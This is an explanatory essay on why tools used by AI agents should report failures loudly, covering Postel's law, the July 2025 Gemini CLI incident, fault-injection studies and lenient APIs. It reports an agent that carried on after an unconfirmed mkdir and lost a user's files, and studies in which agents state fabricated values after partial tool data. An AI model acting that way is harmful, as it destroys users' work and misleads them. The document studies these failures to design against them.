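# Fail-loud tool interfaces as a guard against silent errors in model-generated code

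## What it means for a tool to fail loudly

A tool fails loudly if, when it cannot do what the caller asked, it stops or refuses to start and reports the failure where nobody can mistake it for an ordinary answer. A silent failure is a response marked as successful that does not do or answer what the caller asked. Programmers have argued about this choice for decades, but it matters more now that language models write and run code, because a model may issue dozens of commands in a row without anyone reading each output.

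An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling tools and reading what they return. A *tool* is anything the agent can call, such as a function in a program, a command in a terminal, a database or a web service. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the *runtime* (many papers call it a "harness"), finds the tool call in that text, carries it out and adds the result to what the model reads next. If the runtime drops part of the result, the model produces its next step without seeing that part.

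Most tools have an *error channel*, a way to report failures separately from the data they return. In a language such as Python, a function that cannot produce its value raises an *exception*, which interrupts the normal order of steps and jumps to the code the programmer wrote for that kind of error. If there is no such code, the program ends with an error message. A command-line program returns a number called an *exit code* when it ends, where zero by convention means success and anything else means failure. A web service begins its reply with a three-digit *HTTP status*, such as 200 for success or 404 when there is nothing at the address.

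Gemini CLI's documentation page *Shell Tool (run_shell_command)* describes how Google's coding agent for the terminal ran commands in mid-2025. After each command, the agent received the command's printed output, the text from its separate error stream (stderr), any error message from the process, and the exit code. The page recommends checking stderr, the error message, and the exit code to see whether the command succeeded. These checks work only if programs report their failures reliably. The developers of atloop, a small agent runtime, warn the model that many commands return exit code 0 even when something went wrong, and tell it to judge by the printed text. Judging by the text is also unreliable, because many working programs print progress notes to stderr.

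To *fail loudly*, a tool must stop or refuse when it cannot do the operation as asked, and report the failure in the error channel. Writing a line to a log file that the caller never opens does not count, and neither does a web service returning status 200 with "no such customer" somewhere in the body. An empty result is not always a failure. If a shop has no unpaid orders, an empty list is the right answer to a query for unpaid orders. The list is a silent failure if the tool did not recognize the word "unpaid" and searched for something else.

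Failing loudly is easy to confuse with three related terms. *Failing fast* is about timing. A server that refuses to start because its database password is missing fails faster than one that runs until the first customer arrives, but it could still fail silently by quitting with exit code 0. *Failing closed* is about what a safeguard permits when it breaks. A firewall that loses its rules and blocks all traffic has failed closed, whether or not it reports the fault. *Graceful degradation* means continuing with reduced service, as when a map application loses its connection and shows the last saved map without live traffic. This is compatible with failing loudly if the application marks the traffic data as missing, but not if it shows yesterday's traffic jams as today's.

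### Where a mistake can surface

Suppose an agent writes a script to delete log files more than thirty days old. The cleaning tool has a parameter named `older_than_days`, but the agent writes `older_than`.

A type checker, which examines code without executing it, can catch this mistake before the code runs by comparing the call with the function's declaration, which has no such parameter. If nobody runs a type checker, the tool can catch the mistake when it checks the call against its *schema*, the machine-readable description of its parameters and the values they accept. Without that check, the mistake may surface during execution, when the tool finds that it has no age limit and raises an exception, though it may already have deleted some logs. If the tool instead ignores parameters it does not recognize and treats a missing limit as "no limit", it deletes all the logs and returns an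 exit code of zero, which indicates success. The mistake may then go unnoticed until somebody looks for a missing log days later.

A mistake tends to be harder to fix the later it surfaces. If it surfaces before the tool starts work, nothing on the disk has changed, the error message identifies the wrong word, and the fix is five more characters. If it surfaces during execution, the agent also has to work out how far the tool got, since running the script again might be harmless or might damage a half-finished job. If it surfaces only through its consequences, there is no error message, and whoever investigates has to reason back from a missing file through everything that has happened since. When an agent runs the tool, the false success also stays in the text the model reads, and later steps build on it. The agent may report a successful clean-up and perhaps schedule the same script for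 every night.

Failing loudly is not always better. A silent miss does little harm in a search that anyone can repeat, and a strict checker sometimes rejects code that would have worked. Early checks also cannot catch every mistake. For example, a type checker cannot tell whether a folder will exist on a particular disk when the program runs.

### The robustness principle and the case against it

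The engineers who built the internet long followed a lenient rule known as the robustness principle, Postel's law, or "be liberal in what you accept". *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) traces it to RFC 760, an early specification of the Internet Protocol that Jon Postel edited in 1980. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish standards and advice.) Under that specification, an implementation should be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving ...". The aim was to let machines communicate even if people had read the same specification differently. RFC 1958 later restated the principle and went further: "When in doubt, discard faulty input silently, without returning an error message", unless the specification requires one. That comes close to an instruction to fail silently, although a sender who gets no reply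 may suspect a problem.

In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), the Internet Architecture Board reconsiders the rule. Thomson and Schinazi's draft of the RFC replaced an older draft with "postel-was-wrong" in its name, and the final text is milder than that name. Thomson and Schinazi keep the parts of the rule that concern surviving software defects and attacks, but they object to tolerating input that the specification does not provide for.

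They argue that tolerating errors entrenches them over the years. If one program sends something slightly wrong and the receivers accept it, nobody repairs the sender. The fault spreads until it becomes a de facto standard that every new program has to accommodate. One of their examples comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Some widely deployed servers cut the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, which the protocol allowed. Developers of client software had to learn about this bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

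Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable states. If most receivers are strict, a faulty new implementation fails at once, and its developers have to fix it before anyone can use it. Faulty implementations come into use when most receivers are lenient, and later receivers then have to tolerate the same faults. The evidence is protocol maintainers' experience rather than a controlled comparison, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on anyone being careless.

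They also limit their own advice, which assumes that people can update the software. That is not true of every device. Some flexibility helps where non-experts write the input, as with HTML, the language of web pages. A strict response can also be disproportionate. In BGP, the protocol networks use to announce routes to each other, the original specification required a router to reset the whole session when it received an invalid update. Routers often copy parts of such updates from their neighbours without checking them, so the sender may not have made the error. Many operators instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later RFC turned that practice into precise rules. It seems to me that a tool should stop only the operation that went wrong and leave the rest running.

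 Put more plainly, a loud failure needs a sensible scope as well as a clear message.

The case for strictness is stronger when the caller is a model. When a strict protocol implementation rejects a connection, a developer has to learn of the failure and release a fix. An agent writes each call afresh, so a rejection that identifies the faulty parameter can lead to a corrected call seconds later, provided the model acts on it, which has to be tested by experiment. Strictness is therefore less of a burden, while leniency does more harm because the model reads only what the tool returns. A person who drags files into a folder can see whether the folder is there, but an agent that gets back an exit code of zero and no text has to make another call to find out.

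### The Gemini CLI loss of July 2025

A much-discussed case shows how hard it can be to find out afterwards what went wrong. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI on a Windows computer. Gupta is not a developer, according to a Mashable report that Slashdot quotes. The request was to rename the folder in which the agent was working and to move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". From WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's post, copied on frontpage, the sequence looks like this:

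1. The agent noted that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. By Gupta's account no folder appeared, but the agent went on as if it had.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for all the files in the current folder, and the two dots for the folder one level up.
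4. Subfolders stayed behind, because this form of the command takes only files, and the agent then tried to move those separately.
5. Gupta looked for the new folder, did not find it, and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent could not find the files either.

According to Gupta, `move` can also rename files. Because there was no folder called "anuraag_xyz project", Windows used those words as a new file name. Each file got that name in turn and replaced the one before it, so only the last file was left.

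Whether this can happen depends on which Windows shell (the program that interprets typed commands) runs `move`. The older shell is cmd, and the newer one is PowerShell, where `move` is another name for Move-Item. The table draws on Microsoft's manual pages for cmd and for PowerShell (*Move-Item*), and on tldr's *move*, a short community guide that covers the renaming.

| Situation | `move` in cmd | `move` in PowerShell |
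|---|---|---|
| The target is an existing folder | Puts the file inside | Puts the file inside |
| One file; nothing has the target's name | Renames the file | Renames the file |
| One file; another file has the target's name | Asks before overwriting, except in a batch script | Raises an error, unless the caller adds `-Force` |
| Several files; nothing has the target's name | Users' reports conflict | Renames the first file, then raises an error |

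So the renaming is real, but the chain of overwrites is doubtful. In PowerShell, moving the second file should have caused an error. A forum user in *Script to copy and move files* tried this and got an error, which they thought `-Force` would suppress; the agent's command had no `-Force`. But the agent was probably not using PowerShell. According to Gemini CLI's documentation from before the incident, the program passed Windows commands to cmd. Gupta does seem to have started it from a PowerShell window, though, since the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to a purported "full powershell conversation".

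The behavior of cmd is less clear. One commenter on frontpage wrote that a wildcard move to a single name aborts with "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another wrote that the move creates the missing folder. Either would have saved the files. The prompt before overwriting should also have interrupted the move, though Microsoft doesn't document what happens when another program passes the command to cmd and nobody is there to answer. A third commenter pointed out that Gupta's explanation requires one surviving file with the folder's name, but the printed output shows none.

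Gupta's report is the source for the loss itself, and neither of the two explanations for it is strong evidence. Gupta admitted to "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and wrote the technical analysis with the help of AI. The other explanation, that `mkdir` "likely failed silently", is a guess the model produced after the fact. The runtime had fields for an exit code and an error message, so an ordinary `mkdir` failure should have left a trace in them. Perhaps it did and the model missed it, perhaps the runtime lost it, or perhaps the folder did exist for a while somewhere nobody looked. The AI Incident Database qualifies its account with "reportedly" and "allegedly", which seems right.

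In all of these versions, the mistake happened during execution and came to light when Gupta looked at the desktop. It could have been caught sooner with little effort. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta faulted the agent for not checking that the folder existed after `mkdir`. The command could also have been stricter. When one commenter on frontpage put a backslash after the target's name, which marks it as a folder, cmd reported that it could not find the path and moved nothing. JP Software, which makes another Windows shell, documents the same use of the backslash, and its `move` stops when given a list of several files to move to a single file name.

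Google has since switched the shell for Windows commands to PowerShell, according to Gemini CLI's current documentation, *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*. The same command would therefore now be subject to different rules about overwriting. A model can only account for that difference if its input identifies the shell. Docker's agent runtime includes the shell's name in the tool description, along with warnings about commands that will not work there.

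## Whether agents notice when a tool fails

The case for strict tools depends on the assumptions that agents act on error messages and that they would often miss the same faults without them. Researchers test both assumptions by *fault injection*. They give an agent a task and tools, make a tool misbehave at a chosen point, and record what the agent does next.

In an early experiment, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024, *Tools Fail*) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong answer from a broken calculator. Each answer had a changed digit, a shifted magnitude or a flipped sign. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it, and some did far worse than they had without a calculator. They did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's answer. GPT-4 then judged more than 90% of cases correctly, and the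 larger models could often reject a wrong answer to a problem they could not solve themselves.

In that easier version, though, the models answered an explicit question about a single number, whereas an agent in the middle of a job reads many results without being asked whether it believes them.

### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested agents on longer jobs. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Its simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service, run as ordinary programs and keep track of what the agent has changed. Kraishan chose 24 tasks, typically with five user requests each, and ran six models on them twice under five conditions. With some extra runs to test a change in the prompt, that came to 1,920 trials. One condition had no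 fault. Each of the others had one of these four:

- **Timeout:** the call returns an error because the service took too long.
- **Missing tool:** the tool disappears, and the call returns a message that it is unavailable.
- **Renamed parameter:** the tool rejects the call because of an unknown argument.
- **Corrupted value:** the call succeeds, but the content is wrong. A number may be off by 20 to 60 percent, or a list may lack an item.

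The first three faults fail loudly, while the corrupted value fails silently. A separate model, which was not told which trials contained a fault, then read the tool call, the result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The last column of the table shows how often the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.

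| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, the agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials. The rates for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters are nearly identical. All three failures produce an error message, though an agent needs to retry after a timeout, make a new plan when a tool is missing and correct the call when a parameter has been renamed.

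The 58.8% detection rate for wrong values includes some detections that would have happened anyway, because the judge also recorded a problem in 26.8% of trials without a fault. If false alarms are equally common when the value is wrong, then among cases without a false alarm, the corruption itself alerted the agent in about 44%, and an error message did so in about 88%. These estimates are rough, partly because the fault-free figure comes from the middle of each run, whereas the corruption usually occurred at the second step.

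The environments also produced some natural errors, such as failed logins, which Kraishan left out of the 26.8%. Agents acknowledged 90% of these, about the same rate as for injected errors, which is reassuring. The judge is a weaker point of the study, since it agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample of 92 trials.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

To measure whether agents recovered from a fault, Kraishan compared the final state of the environment with the state that the same model reached without a fault. Models vary from run to run, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the missing tool was the only fault that clearly did damage.

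Corrupted values hardly affected recovery, even though the agents missed so many of them, because the fault changed only what the tool returned, not the environment. If an agent reads a wrong fuel level and repeats it to the user, the car in the simulation still has the right amount of fuel. The user has the wrong number, but the score doesn't include what the user was told.

Within a given type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent had noticed a problem. This fell to about 1.3 times, which could be chance, once Kraishan also allowed for differences between the models, possibly because some models are better at both noticing and recovering. The overall recovery rates don't show this advantage (55.6% when agents noticed a problem and 55.7% when they did not) because corrupted values are both the hardest fault to notice and one of the easiest to "recover"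 from.

Other tests that look only at the end state have the same blind spot. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) ran 1,280 trials with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. Incomplete responses appeared almost harmless, with 97.5% of tasks still passing. The pass rate was lowest, at 93.75%, when a service refused calls because they came too quickly. With 80 runs per type of fault, the difference is three runs. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which used faults copied from real incidents, gives a better idea of what a pass can hide. Wrong values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where they could be traced, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

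### What agents tell the user after a fault

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the agent's final answer instead. Their agents worked with real files and file permissions, real databases, a local web server and a restricted shell. Each of the 30 tasks had a known answer and an alternative route to it if the obvious one failed. Four models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault of one of nine types.

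A judge model labeled each final answer as correct, an *honest failure*, or a *fabrication*. In an honest failure, the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. In a fabrication, it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported a total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

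Overall, 17.3% of runs ended in fabrication, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for the smaller Llama. Fabrication was much more common when the tool returned partial data (38.3% of runs) than when the operating system refused permission to read a file (15.3%, with 78.1% ending in honest failure). The figure for partial data is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs where that fault fired, it had no effect because the targeted call had returned something the injector could not degrade, such as a single row.

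Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their results support that ranking, but the type of fault accounts for only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%.

Partial data and refused permission give the agent different things to read, but they also affect different tools, and a refused file may leave fewer ways to reach the answer. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that varied only the *payload*, the content that the tool returned. The fault always affected the same tool at the same point and lasted equally long.

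| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A denial (data unavailable) | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that failing loudly helps. Agents fabricated less than half as often after a denial as after partial data. They gave more correct answers, while the share of honest failures hardly changed, presumably because an agent that knows its data is missing looks for it elsewhere. An empty result worked almost as well as a denial, so the main danger is content that looks like an answer.

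A clear denial reduced fabrication much less in the weaker model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a denial, while the rates for the smaller Llama were 37% and 33%.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. They say the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives it, without flagging it or trying again, and bases its answer on it. When agents repeated a visibly failing call three or more times, 7.0% of runs ended in fabrication, compared with 20.7% when they repeated it at most once. This seems to be evidence against the rival explanation that agents keep retrying, accumulate confusing output and finally invent something as they run out of steps.

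That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails. All the runs with partial data therefore fall into the low-retry group, and agents fabricate most in those runs. It is more informative to look only at runs with partial or garbled data. In 91% of them, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of that group ended in fabrication. It is unclear whether checking again would have helped, since only 55 runs had more than one repeat and the tool kept returning degraded data anyway. Still, the idea that agents accept bad data when they first receive it fits both the payload experiment and the gap that Kraishan found between error messages and wrong values.

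### Whether more reasoning helps

If agents accept bad data too quickly, giving them more time to think ought to help. The two studies seem to disagree about this.

Kraishan's six models are three pairs, one each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair has a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and a model that answers directly. The reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the other models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered no more often than the others.

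Kaynar and colleagues instead removed the agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before each action. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data.

Both results can be true because the comparisons differ. Kaynar and colleagues compared some written reasoning with none. In Kraishan's study, even the ordinary models were told to work step by step, so the comparison was between some reasoning and more. A few sentences about a result may be enough to catch an obvious gap, and longer deliberation may add little.

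The studies also counted different things. Kraishan looked at what the agent said right after the fault, and acknowledges that an agent that noticed a problem but did not mention it would count as having missed it. This could partly explain why reasoning models reported fewer problems even though they changed course more often. The 9.3-point difference also combines all four faults, three of which come with an error message, so it does not show how reasoning affects the detection of wrong values in particular. The difference was 16.6 points for the Qwen pair but only 4.0 for the DeepSeek pair, which could be due to chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

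The studies do agree that extra reasoning did not make the agents succeed more often. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, 45.6% of answers were correct with chain of thought and 45.5% without it. Without chain of thought, however, honest failures fell from about 37% to 29% and fabrication rose. Writing out their reasoning seems to have helped the agents admit that they had no answer.

### What a prompt can do

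The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Kraishan tried this with the two Claude models by adding a prompt line that told them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. This made no difference, as the models noticed 60.6% of the corrupted values without the line and 59.6% with it.

Kaynar and colleagues added a short clause telling the agent to report unavailable data and never make up a value. This lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The improvement came mostly from faults with an explicit error. An agent can follow such an instruction only if it knows that data is missing. After a refused permission, for instance, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%.

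Warnings worked better in the calculator experiment, where Sun and colleagues told the models that the tool could sometimes be wrong and that they should verify its output. With step-by-step reasoning, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%. But when the task was to accept or reject the calculator's answer, such warnings also led the smaller models to reject many correct answers.

Kraishan suggests that a warning helps with a single output but becomes less effective partway through a longer task. That can't be the whole explanation, because a longer warning also helped in a test with many steps. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. They compared a standard prompt with one that warned of faulty tools. The second prompt told the agent to check that fields were present and values plausible, and to stop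 and report if no tool could do a necessary step.

When a tool returned nonsense on its first call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.75% of tasks with the standard prompt and 27.75% with the warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 6.75% to 43.25%. Both still fell well short of the more than 70% of tasks they completed when nothing went wrong. Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from explicit faults 37 percentage points more often, on average, than from silent ones.

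Zhu and colleagues' instructions for creating the nonsense also required errors that would be obvious to a human or an AI, such as physically impossible values and internal contradictions. A number that is 20 to 60 percent off, by contrast, may look normal. This could be one reason why the warning worked in ToolMaze and Kraishan's line did not. Another possible reason is that the ToolMaze prompt gave more specific advice about what to look for and what to do. Kraishan's basic prompt also already told agents to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have discouraged them from raising problems.

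Prompts don't close much of the gap, so some researchers have moved the checking outside the agent. Kaynar and colleagues had a second model monitor the first. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reuses the ToolMaze tasks to test checks built into the runtime.

### Newer models and more realistic faults

The studies by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues both used small or older models and injected one artificial fault per run. Two other studies from October 2026 each address one of these limits.

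Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on workflows from real e-commerce systems. They replayed part of a recorded workflow and then let the agent take over. At that point the record contained either the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure. A plausible wrong value might describe a user as interested in blockchain when the user mostly watches local football and one of the videos mentioned a cryptocurrency for fans. The agent could always get the correct value by calling the right tool again.

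Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 34% of the wrong values and GPT-5.5 noticed 28%. The other eight models noticed between 21% and 26%. These rates are lower than Kraishan's, but the definition is stricter, since the agent had to identify the problem and act on it. By that standard, even obvious failures counted as noticed less than 60% of the time. Agents may also find it harder to question a record taken over from someone else than the result of a call they have just made.

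Claude Opus 4.8 completed 77% of tasks when the value was correct, 51% after an obvious failure and 40% after a silent error. GPT-5.5 completed 72%, 53% and 36%. The advantage of an obvious failure over a silent error was smaller for Opus than for any other model tested, which suggests that better models may narrow the gap. Both developers have since released stronger models, so the gap may now be smaller.

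The models noticed about a third of wrong numbers but only about a tenth of categories that were too broad or too narrow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only to someone who remembers the context.

The results also show that agents can fail after noticing a problem. Agents that noticed a problem and called the source tool again completed 66% of tasks, compared with 39% for those that noticed but did not call it again. Some agents retrieved usable evidence and still went wrong. One worked out the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, then made up its own definition of the period in question and chose the wrong comment. A prompt that made the agent consider whether to trust each result before using it led three models to notice more errors and call the source again more often. Task success rose only modestly, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it did not rise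 at all.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used public bug reports to get a more realistic mix of faults. They classified 57,240 discussions from the software repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents call tools, and injected faults in the proportions they found there. About 71% of the faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed content, and the rest were delays or missing responses. More than 90% were permanent, so retrying would not help.

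Under this mix, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Of the two versions of the open model gpt-oss that the study compared, the 120-billion-parameter version kept no larger a share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter version. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that across six open models, a tenfold increase in size came with a gain of about 18 percentage points on tasks without faults, but only about 5 points in recovery from faults.

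The drop in scores suggests that a single fault is a milder test than a tool that stays broken. The proportions call for some caution, though, because bug reports over-represent persistent, reproducible faults, as Iannillo and colleagues point out. People also report only what they notice, so the true share of silent failures is probably higher than 19%.

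## Tools that accept requests they do not understand

Researchers inject silent faults on purpose, but many live services produce them without any help. A common cause is *lenient handling*, in which a service ignores or reinterprets input it does not recognize and answers anyway. Under *strict handling*, it would reject the same request with an error. When a request and a service do not fit each other, the agent can get a misleading answer in four ways:

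- *Empty result.* The service looks for the unknown value in its records and finds nothing. A search for staff in "engineering" comes back empty because the service has no department with that name.
- *Dropped filter.* The service discards a condition and answers a broader question. A search for companies with 51 to 200 employees returns companies of every size.
- *Reinterpreted value.* The service replaces the value with another. A request for 500 records per page returns 100, the service's maximum.
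- *Weakened request.* The model itself changes the request to fit the documented values. The user wants certified pre-owned cars, and the model searches for used ones.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent one commercial people-search service four calls that differed only in the spelling of a job level and the format of a company-size range. They found both an empty result and a dropped filter.

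| Job level | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none | 160,884 |

All four calls returned HTTP status 200 and no error. The service's term is `vp`, but its schema defined the field only as text, so `vice_president` was valid under the schema. An agent that gets zero records could easily report that companies of this size have no vice presidents.

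The hyphen in `51-200` did more harm because it produced what looked like a good answer instead of an empty result. The service expects a comma. It returned 160,884 records, exactly as many as it did with no range at all, which indicates that it ignored the range. Fewer than one in five of those people work at companies of the right size.

### A test with three calls

Nobody can spot a dropped filter from a single response. Li and colleagues therefore compare three calls that differ in one parameter. The first leaves the parameter out, the second gives it a valid value, and the third gives it an altered value of the kind a model might plausibly write, such as a synonym or a hyphen in place of a comma. They then compare the number of results and the first five records:

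- If the service rejects the altered call, that is an honest error.
- If the altered call gives the same results as the valid one, the service understood it, and nothing is wrong.
- If it gives the same results as the call without the parameter, the service dropped the filter.
- If it returns nothing although the valid call returned something, it is a silent empty result.
- Any other result means that the service reinterpreted the value.

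Live data can change between calls, which complicates the comparison. One query returned 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042, so the test repeats the first call to measure this drift. The test is also inconclusive for any parameter whose valid value does not change the results. Li and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 parameters for this reason. The services may have been ignoring some of them, in which case the test understates the problem.

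After further exclusions, 219 altered calls remained, covering 71 parameters and 27 vendors. The services interpreted some of these correctly. For the rest, the outcome depended on how the vendor had published the rule that the call broke. When the schema contained the rule in a form that software can check, such as a list of allowed values or a numeric limit, the service returned an error in all 111 cases. When the rule appeared only in the description's text, the call failed silently in 44 of 61 cases.

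The perfect score mainly confirms that a validator enforces the rules in the published schema. All the calls went through Monid, a company that resells access to many data services and checks each request against that schema. Its validator produced 110 of the 111 explicit errors, and those requests never reached the vendors. The 44 silent failures are better evidence of how the vendors' tools behave, although they are not 44 independent cases because several altered calls often tested the same parameter.

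Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They point out that the findings are unflattering to the vendors rather than favorable to Monid, but Monid runs a validating intermediary, and evidence that such an intermediary catches errors suits its business. The sample is also narrow, covering only services that Monid offers and only calls that read data, cost two cents or less, and could be given a valid value to start from.

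### How many rules software can check

In a part of the study that does not depend on Monid, Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public descriptions of APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a service. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that software can check, and 7.5% had a list of allowed values.

Some of the other 84.8% are fine as they are, since a field for a person's name should accept almost anything. More worryingly, 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose that the schema left out. Few individual parameters had such rules, though. Only 0.3% of the public parameters had a list of values that appeared in prose alone, compared with 2.4% of those on Monid. Li and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because software generates many public schemas from source code and copies the lists across, while people who write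 descriptions for agents tend to explain the values in a sentence.

If they are right, tools written for agents may have more of these gaps than ordinary web services. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) launched a random sample of servers that offer tools through MCP and found no serious formal errors in the schemas of 2,766 tools. But a well-formed schema can still accept any text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that 77% of parameter descriptions in a separate set of 1,856 MCP tools stated usage constraints in prose, though some of those constraints may also be in the schemas.

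### Wrong counts from research databases

Scientific databases have the same problem. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi tested 15 public research APIs with deliberate mistakes in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. They requested an unfiltered count and a correctly filtered one, then tried two or three plausible but wrong filter names. For example, they sent `organism=human` to the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which expects `human[orgn]` inside the search text.

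Ten of the 15 ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count without warning. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, which is 691 times too many. GitHub's search returned about three times too many, which is much harder to notice.

Dip and colleagues also tried misspelled filter values and requests for too many records per page. Three APIs silently ignored a misspelled value, and six of the 14 they could test for page length returned fewer records than requested and gave no error. In all, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently in at least one way.

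An API can be strict about one mistake and lenient about another. ClinicalTrials.gov rejected wrong filter names but silently shortened overlong pages. UniProtKB, a protein database, rejected bad values and overlong pages but ignored wrong names. OpenAlex, Crossref and openFDA rejected all three kinds of mistake, so strict handling is feasible for large public services. With only a few probes per API, the audit shows that these failures are easy to provoke, but not how often agents run into them.

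Information can also go missing between the API and the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 databases in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools packaged for agents. Each database has an API, and code called a *wrapper* turns that API into tools. The researchers confirmed 91 failures by hand and traced 52 of them to the APIs and 25 to the wrappers.

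The search tool for EMDB, an archive of molecular structures with more than 61,000 entries, returned at most 1,000. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes and viruses, removed the quality scores that the API supplied with each genome. ChIP-Atlas treated phospho-SMAD3, a chemically modified protein, as plain SMAD3.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that these counts do not estimate how common such failures are. They had a language model search the documentation for likely faults and then tested for those faults. The counts also include functions that a database's website has but its API lacks, which are missing features rather than mishandled requests. The wrapper failures matter most for tool design, because making the underlying service strict would not fix them.

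### Moving the rules into the schema

Li and colleagues also tested a repair. They gave twelve models tasks in ordinary English, such as finding engineers at US companies. The description of one search field, `department`, gave only one example, "executive", out of at least 17 accepted values. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a value that the service did not accept. When the schema included the accepted values as a closed list, the models made this error in 0 of 89 attempts.

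The descriptions of two other fields already listed the values, and the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts on those fields. Models can therefore follow a list in prose, but putting the list in the schema lets a validator catch the remaining mistakes.

Retrying after an empty result is a poor substitute for an error message. In 94 runs that ended with no records, agents tried another value 11 times and never found one that worked. When the task was to find information security staff, they tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted value was `it`. One agent removed the filter and got 42,619,384 records.

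The repair itself is short. This example combines the department field with the range for company size from the people search. Before:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "department": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'."
    },
    "employees_range": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Company headcount range."
    }
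  }
}
```

After:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "department": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["administrative", "communication", "consulting",
               "design", "education", "executive", "health", "hr",
               "it", "legal", "management", "marketing", "operations",
               "product", "research", "sales", "support"],
      "description": "If no value fits, tell the user. Do not pick the nearest."
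    },
    "employees_range": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[0-9]+,[0-9]+$",
      "description": "Minimum and maximum headcount, e.g. 51,200."
    }
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

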